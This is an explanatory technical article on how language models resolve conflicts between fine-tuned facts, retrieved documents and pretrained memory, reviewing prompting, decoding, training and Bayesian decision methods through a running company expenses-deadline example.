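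The poor result for continued pretraining may also be due more to the setup than to the method. Yang and colleagues placed their adapters only in the attention layers, and Derehag cites research in which adapters in the early feed-forward layers stored facts better.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when facts change. *KARLA* (2026) trained a model to look up values in an external knowledge base, then replaced each entity's facts with those of another entity. Ordinary models needed further LoRA training to learn the new values, whereas this model could use them without any change to its weights. But it sometimes answered with the memorized value instead of the retrieved one.

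### When all three sources disagree

No published experiment appears to test the situation in the expenses example, where a fine-tuned fact is out of date, the retrieved document is current and pretrained memory holds a third answer. The closest is a three-way test by Zheng, Hu and colleagues in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (October 2026). They chose 3,268 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from memory. For each question, they put one false answer in the context and a different one in an adapter that a second network had generated from text.

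The model gave the answer from the context in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2% and its pretrained answer in 8.8%. The rest matched none of the three. The model kept its pretrained answer mainly where it had been most certain of it. The placement of a false statement mattered more than its content. When the researchers swapped the two false statements between the context and the adapter, the overall split hardly changed, and the model still followed the context in 71% of the cases where it had done so before.

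If the expenses question worked the same way, 45 days would be the most common answer, but 60 would appear more than a quarter of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because both added facts in the experiment were false, neither had a date, and a generated adapter is a weaker way to store a fact than SDF. The model was also unreliable at combining facts from the three sources. An assistant could have similar trouble if the 45-day limit is in the retrieved policy but the rule for which day the count starts is only in the weights.

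Slocum and colleagues tested firmer fine-tuned facts against a document, though with only two competing answers. They gave their SDF models a web search result that described the truth in detail, and belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. The same models had mostly kept the belief through four turns of argument. For most kinds of facts, a false search result swayed the original model about as much as a true one swayed the SDF model, so facts from fine-tuning and pretraining seem similarly vulnerable to an authoritative document. In the T5 experiments by Longpre and colleagues, however, answers seen in fine-tuning were much harder for a passage to displace, but that model was far older and smaller.

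A document stating the current policy would therefore probably override an outdated fine-tuned fact in most cases. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that models almost always followed up-to-date documents, but that outdated documents also overturned answers the models had given correctly without retrieval. After the company retrains its model on the 45-day rule, an old handbook in the search results could lead the model to answer 60 days again.

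A company could run the missing test itself by fine-tuning copies of one model on the 60-day rule with different methods, checking that each copy answers 60 without any documents, and then supplying the 45-day policy. The method may well matter, since a copy that has only memorized a question and its answer could switch from 60 to 45 more easily than one trained on thousands of documents written as if the 60-day rule were true.

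## Prompts, decoding methods and training that shift the balance

A company that dislikes how its assistant handles conflicting sources can rewrite the prompt, change how the software chooses each token, train the model differently, or have the model compare the sources in several steps before it answers. Most of these methods are easier to use than steering the model's activations.

Some methods aim for fidelity, meaning that the answer should match the document even if the document is wrong. Others aim for truth, meaning that the answer should be correct whichever source it comes from. The two aims conflict when the document is false. Published accuracy figures can refer to either, because tests of fidelity often count the false answer in an altered document as correct.

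### A prompt that asks for a check

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that telling a model to check a document before using it can make false documents more persuasive. They used 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages of similar length for each question: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one leaving the question open. They also collected each model's closed-book answers.

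Under the Baseline prompt, the model could use both the passage and its own knowledge, and had to give the answer it believed correct if they disagreed. Under the Verify prompt, it had to check that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and abstain (decline to answer) if it was not. But it also had to base its answer mainly on the passage. The table gives results in percent for the 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs.

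| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right answer from true passage, Baseline | Right answer from true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Verify made all five models worse with both kinds of passage. In o4-mini, 976 answers changed to the planted falsehood and only six changed away from it. For example, o4-mini could name Xavier Becerra unaided as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary, and it still did under Baseline despite a passage naming Julian Castro. Under Verify, it answered Castro. Adoption of the falsehoods rose more on questions the models could answer unaided. In o4-mini, it rose by 60 percentage points on those questions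 and by 41 points on the other questions.

With true passages, every model lost correct answers under Verify, and more than 90% of those answers became abstentions. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it accepted the false passage and abstained on the true one for 186 of those questions.

The check didn't help, probably because it mostly concerned relevance, sufficiency and consistency, and a fluent false passage can pass all three. Verify let the model use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions, but this was a minor exception to the rule that the passage took priority.

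### Separating the check from the priority rule

Verify adds a check to Baseline and also gives the passage priority. To separate the effects of these two changes, Lai and Huang added two prompts. Passage-first gives the passage priority but omits the check. Soft instructs the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. They compared the four prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, after the models' cutoffs. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent.

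| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 82.3 |
| Passage-first | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Verify | 92.2 | 79.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Soft | 94.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 69.0 |

In every model, giving the passage priority increased adoption, and moving from Passage-first to Verify reduced it. In Llama 4 Maverick, Verify's check lowered adoption by more than the priority rule had raised it, while in o4-mini it removed less than 2 of the 15 points that the rule had added.

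The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the check, because when the passage is insufficient, the model may use its own knowledge under Passage-first but must abstain under Verify. Lai and Huang also ran the comparison only on recent events, which the models knew little about. It therefore doesn't show how much of the damage on older events came from the priority rule, though that rule is the most plausible cause.

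Verify also had a different effect on recent events. Across all 1,802 questions about events after the cutoff, it raised adoption of false answers only in o4-mini, by 13.7 points. Adoption barely changed in GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and it fell by 4 points in DeepSeek-V3, 12 in Llama 4 Maverick and 11 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lai and Huang could test only on these events. The models mostly improved by abstaining. Of the 247 questions on which Claude stopped giving the false answer, it abstained on 243 and answered four correctly. It also abstained more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

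### A warning that favors memory

Another of Lai and Huang's prompts, Adversarial-Aware, warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On events before the cutoff, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had changed to the planted falsehood under Verify, and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline in all five models.

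The warning helped much less on recent events, because a model can't use knowledge it doesn't have. On the 902 most recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. With a further prompt to work out its own answer before reading the passage, it adopted 84.1% of the false answers, slightly more than under Baseline.

These results don't make the warning a good default for an enterprise assistant. True passages about older events usually agreed with what the model already knew, and the model usually had no answer of its own about recent events. Neither case resembles one in which the weights firmly hold an outdated fact. In the expenses example, the warning would instruct the model to prefer the fine-tuned 60 days to the current policy's 45. The study is more useful as a reason to check whether prompts that seem to ask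 only for care also imply which source the model should prefer.

### Context-aware decoding

Prompts affect the model's probabilities only indirectly. Context-aware decoding (CAD) changes them by calculation, and its aim is fidelity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran the model twice for each token, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The run without the document shows what the model would write from memory. Dividing one probability by the other shows how much the document raised each candidate token. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power α that the operator chooses:

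weight = P(with document) × [P(with document) ÷ P(without document)]^α

In logarithms, this becomes:

score = (1 + α) × log P(with document) − α × log P(without document)

The software then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. When α is 0, the result is ordinary decoding.

Suppose the assistant's model has learned last year's 60-day deadline in fine-tuning and now receives the current policy. To keep the sum short, treat each answer as one token and ignore all other answers. Without the document, "45 days" has a probability of 0.1 and "60 days" has 0.9. With the document, they have 0.6 and 0.4. For α = 0.5, the weights are:

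45 days: 0.6^1.5 ÷ 0.1^0.5 ≈ 1.47

60 days: 0.4^1.5 ÷ 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.27

After rescaling, "45 days" has a probability of 1.47 ÷ (1.47 + 0.27), or about 0.85. With α = 1, it would be about 0.95.

The calculation is the same whether or not the document is right. If 60 days were the current rule and the retrieved file were an obsolete draft that said 45, CAD would still raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.85.

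Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) mostly on models that are now old, such as OPT and the first LLaMA. On NQ-Swap, a set of passages with swapped names, CAD raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that gave the passage's false name from 9.6% to 37.7%. CAD also made summaries more consistent with their source articles. Summarization is a better use for it, because a summary should follow its source.

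The method runs the model an extra time for each token. It also needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, which providers of commercial models often don't supply.

### Setting the weight automatically

A fixed α also lowers accuracy when the passage and the model's memory agree. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) edited passages to match the answers Llama-3-70B already gave. Accuracy was then 88.2% with ordinary decoding and 64.0% with CAD at α = 1. Even when both runs favor the same answer, small differences between them can make CAD rank an irrelevant token first. For example, when asked how many steps the CN Tower has, the model using CAD named a police officer who had climbed them quickly.

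AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula but calculates a new α for each token from the difference between the two runs. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

H = −sum over all tokens of P × log₂ P

α = H(average of the two distributions) − average of their two entropies

This α is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. In the expenses example, the entropy is 0.97 with the document and 0.47 without it, for a mean of 0.72. The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.93, so α = 0.93 − 0.72 = 0.21. This raises the probability of "45 days" to about 0.72.

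On passages that agreed with the model's memory, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, close to ordinary decoding. On passages that contradicted it, AdaCAD gave the passage's answer 62.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for CAD. Across four base models and six question sets, AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by an average of 2.4 points, but almost all of this gain came from NQ-Swap, where the false name in the passage counts as correct. On the other five sets, the average gain works out at about 0.2 points.

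CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), can push in either direction. It compares the entropy of the two runs and leaves a token alone if the document made the model more certain. If the document made the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and uses a different score:

score = α × log P(without document) + (1 − α) × log [P(with document) ÷ P(without document)]

A larger α means more reliance on memory. Decoding uses only memory at α = 1 and only the change made by the document at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the memory terms cancel out and the candidates keep their ordinary order. In Llama-3-8B, moving α from 0 to 1 raised the memorization ratio on altered passages from 9.9% to 71.9%, compared with 43.5% for ordinary decoding. Restricting the adjustment to uncertain tokens was important, because without this restriction, and with α at 0, the share of Llama-2-7B's replies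 containing either candidate answer fell from 79% to 31%.

In its automatic mode, CK-PLUG sets α to the entropy with the document divided by the sum of both entropies. For the expenses question, α is 0.97 ÷ 1.44, or 0.67. The table compares the methods on this one example.

| Method | α | Probability of "45 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | none | 0.60 |
| CAD | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| CAD | 1 | 0.95 |
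| AdaCAD | 0.21, automatic | 0.72 |
| CK-PLUG | 0.67, automatic | 0.35 |

By their formulas, AdaCAD and CK-PLUG thus produce opposite answers from the same two distributions. When the distributions disagree, AdaCAD follows the document more closely. CK-PLUG intervenes only when the entropy is higher with the document, and α is then always above 0.5, so its automatic mode can only move the answer toward memory. It also doesn't intervene when a false document makes the model more certain of a wrong answer. With ordinary retrieved passages, the automatic mode improved 20 of 24 results, mostly by a point or two.

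*Parameters vs. Context* recommends adjusting α by hand to suit the quality of the retrieved documents. This is sensible, but it requires the operator to know that quality in advance. Researchers were still revising context-aware decoding in 2026, in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* and *Two Views, Two Strengths*.

### Following the document without misreading it

Pushing a model to rely on its document can make it take the wrong answer from that document more often. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes that models made on passages with altered facts. On one question set, ordinary RAG kept the remembered answer in 16.4% of cases and took the wrong answer from the passage in 7.1%. A decoding method designed for fidelity to the passage cut remembered answers to 9% but raised wrong answers from the passage to 16.4%, so total errors rose. A prompting method had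 nearly the same total as ordinary RAG.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to suppressing memory without looking at what it contains. Their own method, which also aims at fidelity, uses the model's memory to find the parts of the document that matter:

1. The model lists what it would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text from memory, and reduces that text to separate facts.
2. Software splits the document into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to these facts, whether they agree or not.
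3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it adds material from the full document, then reasons step by step to a final answer.

For the expenses question, the model might write from memory that employees have 60 days to file a claim. The software would then select the policy's sentence about 45 days because it is close in meaning, and the model would compare the two numbers before answering.

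With Llama-3.1-8B, FaithfulRAG gave the passage's answer to 86.3% of one set of questions, compared with 69.5% for ordinary RAG and 71.2% for CAD. On unaltered passages from the same source, it scored 96.6%, slightly better than ordinary RAG, while CAD was about 4 points worse. FaithfulRAG's advantage was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, where a simple prompt did slightly better on one question set and a different prompting method did better on another.

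The reasoning in the last step was essential. When Zhang and colleagues only placed the selected chunks in front of the document, average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 59.8%, below ordinary RAG. The method also generates several extra pieces of text for every question. Because answers were scored on agreement with altered passages, the results don't measure whether the model could recognize a passage it should reject.

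### Weighing memory as another source

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, aimed for the correct answer, whichever source it came from. They collected about 1,000 questions and retrieved ten web pages for each with Google Search. In 19.2% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right either only with these pages or only without them. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved pages in 52.6%, so a rule that always favored the same source would have failed in about half of them.

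Astute RAG has the model write a passage from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. The model then receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labeled by source. It groups the passages that agree, sets aside irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each remaining group, and chooses the answer it rates as most reliable. In one example, Claude's own passage named Zachary Levi as the actor who plays Dave in the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* films. Four retrieved pages named Jason Lee, and the model gave that answer a confidence of 95%, compared with 25% for its own.

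When Claude's memory and the retrieved documents conflicted, the method chose the correct side about 80% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 61.7%, from 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 54.5% without retrieval. In its simplest form, the method needs two calls to the model and only slightly more text, and it works with commercial models. Wang and colleagues warn that it depends on a model that follows instructions and reasons well.

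The larger problem with company files is deciding what counts as reliable. The model's answer depends on how many passages agree as well as where they come from, and removing the source labels lowered performance by only 0.6 points in one test. Agreement among web pages is some evidence about who played a film role, but company files can include several copies of a withdrawn rule, which provide no evidence about the current one. If a search returns three copies of last year's handbook and one copy of the new policy, the outdated 60 days would have more support.

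### Adding conflict signals to the input

*Seeing through the Conflict*, published in January 2026, describes transparent conflict resolution (TCR), which also aims at correct answers. TCR gives the model three numbers rather than asking it to write out a comparison. They measure how closely the question and document match in topic, how factually consistent they are, and how well the model could answer on its own.

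The first two numbers come from a pair of encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers. The researchers trained both on facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each fact. The topic encoder learned to place a fact near both its paraphrase and its contradiction, while the fact encoder learned to place it near only the paraphrase. A document that scores high on topic and low on factual consistency therefore probably indicates a conflict.

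Small networks convert the three numbers into input the language model can process. The system puts this input before the prompt, along with 20 trainable vectors (soft tokens). During training, signals count for more if they predict conflicts better. TCR adds only 0.3% more parameters and runs at 94% of the original speed, but it needs an open-weight model.

With Llama-3-8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting. F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. Using one web page per question, TCR answered 54.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and Astute RAG answered 51.2%.

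The paper's claims about resisting misleading documents are less secure. Its abstract reports a 29-point reduction in cases where such documents override correct answers. But its results table labels lower scores on this measure as better, and TCR scores 61.9 on one test where plain prompting scores 19.5. Either the label is reversed or the method made the problem worse. The definition of the factual score is also puzzling because it compares the document with the question, and a question such as "How many days do I have?" contains no number for a policy to contradict.

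Under TCR, the models' behavior depended heavily on the third signal, which scores whether the model can answer without help. When the score was below 0.3, the models replaced their own answer with the document's in about 42% of cases, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. The paper presents this as a simple rule for trusting memory. The rule would work poorly for a company's assistant fine-tuned on last year's handbook, because that training is meant to make the model confident in the handbook's figure of 60 days, even if the figure has since changed.

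### Training on the record of a debate

TRACE changes the weights so that the model needs no extra steps when it answers. In *Parameters vs. Context* (not the paper on CK-PLUG), Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the training data from debates between models. The model being trained first answered a question alone. It then used retrieved passages to propose answers, which a stronger model criticized. A third model decided when to stop the debate, which lasted at most five rounds.

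The researchers compared every proposed answer with the known correct one. They labeled each example by whether memory, the passages or both supported the correct answer, and discarded it if neither did. The debates also supplied wrong answers that the model had leaned toward, including some that had replaced a correct initial answer.

Fine-tuning then makes the correct answer more probable and the tempting ones less so. In simplified form, the main objective is:

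loss = −log P(correct answer) − λ × log [1 − P(wrong answer)]

The constant λ sets how strongly to suppress wrong answers. As a side effect of this kind of training, the model chose the right answer but stopped partway through, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". Huang and colleagues therefore added terms that give more weight to the later tokens of an answer and penalize stopping early.

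The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. The first two columns are for questions that need one fact, and the last is for questions whose passages contradict each other.

| Method | Correct passages | Wrong passages | Contradictory passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 31.7 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary RAG | 74.4 | 11.3 | 59.5 |
| CK-PLUG | 78.7 | 7.9 | 55.0 |
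| Astute RAG | 77.6 | 10.3 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 68.5 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 80.9 | 29.4 | 76.3 |
| TRACE | 86.9 | 37.5 | 90.6 |

TRACE improved both the use of correct passages and the resistance to wrong ones, which a fixed preference for one source can't do. CK-PLUG and Astute RAG resisted wrong passages no better than ordinary RAG. For Astute RAG, this fits the warning that it needs a strong model. Even with TRACE, more than 60% of answers were wrong when the passages were wrong, partly because a small model often doesn't have the correct answer in memory.

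The debates account for only part of the gain. Averaged over six tests with correct or wrong passages, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.8% without them, and to 61.4% without the terms that encourage complete answers. Grading required an exact match, so "First" counted as wrong when the answer was "First Lady of the United States". TRACE also lost its clear lead when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, as they often are in company search results. On one such set, it scored 29.3%, behind Knowledgeable-R1 at 31.5%.

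To train its own assistant this way, a company would need questions with known answers and documents that are sometimes wrong. If many of the documents are wrong, the model may learn to rely too little on a well-maintained policy folder. Whoever trains a model with TRACE has to choose how much weight to give examples where memory was right and examples where the document was right.

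## A decision rule for which source to believe

Choosing those weights for TRACE requires an estimate of how often the assistant's documents will be right in deployment. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue that every method for handling conflicts needs this estimate as an input. They call it the context prior, π, and define it as the probability that an answer found in the retrieved context is right in a given deployment.

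### When to commit to an answer

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability q, giving it earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. The system should therefore give its most probable answer if that answer's probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstain. C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970.

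The threshold rises with the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs L times what a right one gains, the system should commit only if:

q > L ÷ (1 + L)

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same relation in reverse, to set the penalty from the confidence threshold. They propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

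To apply the rule, a system needs a probability for each candidate answer, not just a ranking of the answers by likelihood.

### Why a fixed rule fails somewhere

Pham Van and Tran call a method fixed if it doesn't take π as an input. Astute RAG compares the passages for each question separately, but it is still fixed in this sense, because it works the same way whether a company's files are excellent or poor. If deployments differ only in how often the documents are right, the average score of a fixed method is:

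score(π) = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

This is linear in π. The table applies the formula to three methods that Pham Van and Tran ran on Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GenRead ignores the retrieved document and answers from a passage the model writes itself.

| Method | Score on right documents | Score on wrong documents | 10% of documents right | 50% right | 90% right |
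|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Plain reader (one ordinary prompt) | 55.7 | −19.1 | −12 | 18 | 48 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | −49 | 3 | 54 |

Each of the three methods is best in one of the last three columns. Someone who knew π could pick the best method for each deployment and would score −6, 18 and 54. Each method's score is a line when plotted against π, and the best attainable score is the upper edge of these lines. This edge is convex, meaning that it bends upward. A fixed method falls below it wherever another method does better.

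The proof doesn't show how large the loss is, which depends on the methods and the data. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows π. A system with a badly wrong estimate of π can do worse than a fixed method.

### Combining the prior with evidence

When the document and memory give different answers, at most one of them is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the document are:

odds = (how often documents win past conflicts ÷ how often memory wins them) × (probability of the evidence if the document is right ÷ its probability if memory is right)

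In logarithms, the rule adds a prior to the evidence. The prior describes the deployment, and you can't infer it from a single question. The evidence must differ depending on which source is right.

Here is an invented case. An internal memo tells employees that the law gives them 28 days to contest a dismissal. The statute says 21, which is also what the model remembers. The company's memo can't change the statute, so this is a question of truth. (The next section deals with questions that a document settles by its authority.)

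Suppose the company has checked its past conflicts of this kind and found that the memo was right in 70% of them, memory in 20% and neither in 10%. The system now asks the model the question six times without the memo, and the model answers "21 days" every time. In past checks, the model gave six identical answers half the time when memory was right and a tenth of the time otherwise.

| Which source is right | Share of past conflicts | Chance of six identical answers | Product | Probability (rounded) |
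|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (21 days) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Memo (28 days) | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

For memory, the product is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing by the total of 0.18 gives a 0.56 probability that memory is right. The memo is right in most conflicts, but the six identical answers are five times as likely if memory is right, which is just enough to outweigh the memo's record.

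If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5 and the system should answer 21 days. But an employee who misses a legal deadline may lose her claim. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.9 and answering would lose about 3.4 points on average, so the system should not commit to either number.

Using a single penalty for all errors also ignores that one error here is worse than the other. An employee who is told she has 21 days when she has 28 only hurries, but she may file too late if she is told 28 and has 21. With a separate penalty for each error, giving the shorter deadline could be the better choice even at a probability of 0.56.

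### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

AdaCAD sets its weight by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays the same if the model's distributions with and without the document trade places.

In the earlier expenses calculation, "45 days" had a probability of 0.1 without the document and 0.6 with it, and AdaCAD's weight was 0.21. The weight is also 0.21 in the reverse case, where the model favors 45 days on its own and an old handbook moves it to 60. AdaCAD pushes toward the document both times, which helps in the first case and does harm in the second if 45 days is the current rule.

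Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the divergence is uninformative. Firmly held memories might differ more from a contradicting document and also be right more often, in which case a large divergence would favor memory. Pham Van and Tran therefore prove a conditional result: if the divergence is unrelated to which source is right, no rule based on it can beat the best rule that ignores it. Experiments are needed to test whether this condition holds.

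### The GRACE tests

Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test this. Its questions come with facts from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores them as links such as "Barbie, owned by, Mattel". Each question has four versions of its context: one with the right answer, one with the answer missing, one with a wrong answer in its place, and one with both answers. The question and the model's closed-book answer stay the same across versions, so differences in a method's score come from the context.

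The tests covered thirteen methods on Llama-3.1-8B and nine of them on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using 675 questions. No method did well with both right and wrong contexts. On Qwen, most scored between 64 and 72 with right contexts and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. Astute RAG lost only 8 points with wrong contexts but scored just 40 with right ones.

AdaCAD's weight behaved as the condition requires. In Llama, it was higher for wrong contexts than for right ones, so it detected conflicts to some extent. But among the wrong contexts, its average at the first token of the answer was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

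The next table covers the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly on its own, with a wrong context supplied. Figures are percentages.

| Method | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 16.5 | 32.2 | 51.3 |
| Plain reader | 19.9 | 12.0 | 68.2 |
| CAD | 47.9 | 11.2 | 40.8 |
| AdaCAD | 69.7 | 12.7 | 17.6 |

Amplifying the context may turn abstentions into wrong answers, as Pham Van and Tran conclude, but that doesn't explain the whole table. AdaCAD made more errors than CAD even though it amplified the context less. Its weight could not exceed 0.69 in this test, while CAD ran with α = 1. The plain reader also had a different prompt, which told it to report insufficient information if neither source supported an answer. Running ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of amplification. The plain reader was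 also cautious only with Llama. With Qwen, it gave a wrong answer to 72.4% of the comparable questions.

### A method that takes the prior as an input

Their own method gathers evidence about the model's knowledge before the model answers:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the supplied facts. It does this six times, and the system counts how many runs produce each note.
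2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The system then words the note as "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes, and reports separately what the context states and what it knows itself.
4. A trained classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The system adjusts these estimates for π and commits only above one half.

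The adjustment applies to candidates that come from the context:

new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀, which was 0.25, is the share of correct contexts in the selector's training data. Suppose the selector gives the document's answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. If the operator sets π to 0.9, the formula multiplies the odds by 27, and the probability becomes about 0.95.

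The formula leaves the probability of the model's own answer unchanged. In a conflict, that probability should fall as π rises, since the two answers can't both be right. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge that the system may therefore choose the model's own answer too readily when π is high.

When one context in four was right, the method scored 45.3 on Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 on Llama, compared with 27.5. Other tests varied the share of right contexts and set π to that share each time. With half the contexts right, the method led the best existing one by 21.3 points on Qwen and 4.4 on Llama. With 99% right, it led by 1.5 points on Qwen and 0.7 on Llama, differences too small to distinguish from zero.

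Most of the gain came from the notes. Removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points on Qwen and 14.4 on Llama, which left the system no better than a plain reader on Qwen and somewhat worse on Llama. Just permitting a model to use its knowledge had achieved little. On questions Qwen could answer unaided, the plain reader was right only 8.2% of the time when the context was wrong, while the full set of notes raised this to 67.0%.

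These results are probably close to the best the method can do. The selector trained on the same kind of question, and the system received the true value of π. Many of the wrong facts were also easy to spot, such as Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. An outdated deadline would look much more plausible. The method is also slow, taking 5.2 seconds per question on Qwen compared with 0.07 for the plain reader.

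### Where the gains vanish

The method can't help when the model has no useful knowledge of the subject. Pham Van and Tran tested it on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Qwen alone answered 60% of them wrongly. The method scored 2.0 with π at 0.25 and 8.8 with π at 0.99, while the plain reader scored 11.4.

It also hurt performance on facts that change. On questions about the owners and leaders of organizations, it scored 16.1 points below the plain reader on Qwen when the context was right, because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead.

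For statutes, regulations, internal policies and prices, Pham Van and Tran recommend a π of 0.9 or more, since the document is usually newer than the model's memory. In the invented case, this advice would favor the memo, even though the memo misstates the law. It may still be good advice overall, because a company can't tell in advance which of its memos are wrong.

### Estimating the prior

A company can estimate the prior by auditing past answers. Staff would draw a random sample of questions on which the document and the model's closed-book answer differed, look up the right answer in the statute or another reliable record, and note which source was correct. Complaints would make a poor sample, because employees mostly complain about wrong answers.

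The sample may need to be large. In the invented case, memory reaches a probability of one half only if it was right in more than a sixth of past conflicts. If an audit of 100 conflicts finds memory right in 20, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share could be above or below a sixth. Narrowing the margin enough to exclude a sixth would take about 550 conflicts. The same audit of 100 is enough to show that memory falls short of the higher threshold of 0.9, which would require it to be right in more than 64% of conflicts.

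The share of conflicts in which the documents are right also differs from π, which covers all questions for which the context gives an answer. Suppose the documents and the model agree on 80% of questions and are always right when they do. If the documents are right in 70% of the remaining cases, π is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94. A company that used 0.94 as the documents' accuracy in conflicts would trust them too much in the cases where the choice of source matters.

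When no audit is available, Pham Van and Tran suggest setting π to 0.25 for unverified documents, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. They leave estimating π from unlabeled questions to future work. A rough setting was good enough on GRACE, where the method's score on Qwen stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 for every π tested from 0.1 to 0.5. ClashEval, where only 11% of documents were right, required a more accurate setting. Setting π to 0.99 there lowered its score on Llama from −26.5 to −65.2, below every other method in the test.

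### Measuring the model's confidence

The other input is how far to trust the model's own answer. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this as situated faithfulness, which means that a model should give the right answer whether the document is right or wrong, by comparing its confidence in its own knowledge with its confidence in the document. They measured it by averaging a model's accuracy with right documents and its accuracy with wrong ones, weighted equally, which amounts to assuming a π of 0.5.

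The models tested are now old, but the results show how much a confidence estimate can improve accuracy. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o answered 90.7% correctly without a document and 23.3% with a wrong one. A rule that kept the model's own answer when the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise used the document's answer, raised accuracy with wrong documents to 88.0%. It lowered accuracy with correct documents by 3 percentage points.

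Huang and colleagues also let the models weigh the two sources in their own reasoning. Across six question sets, this approach beat the threshold rule for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not for Llama-3-8B. In one example, Llama correctly listed the years in which Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago, then accepted a document that put him in Philadelphia. Rules based on confidence in the model's own answer worked better than rules based on confidence in the document. This supports Pham Van and Tran's decision to gather evidence about the model's side.

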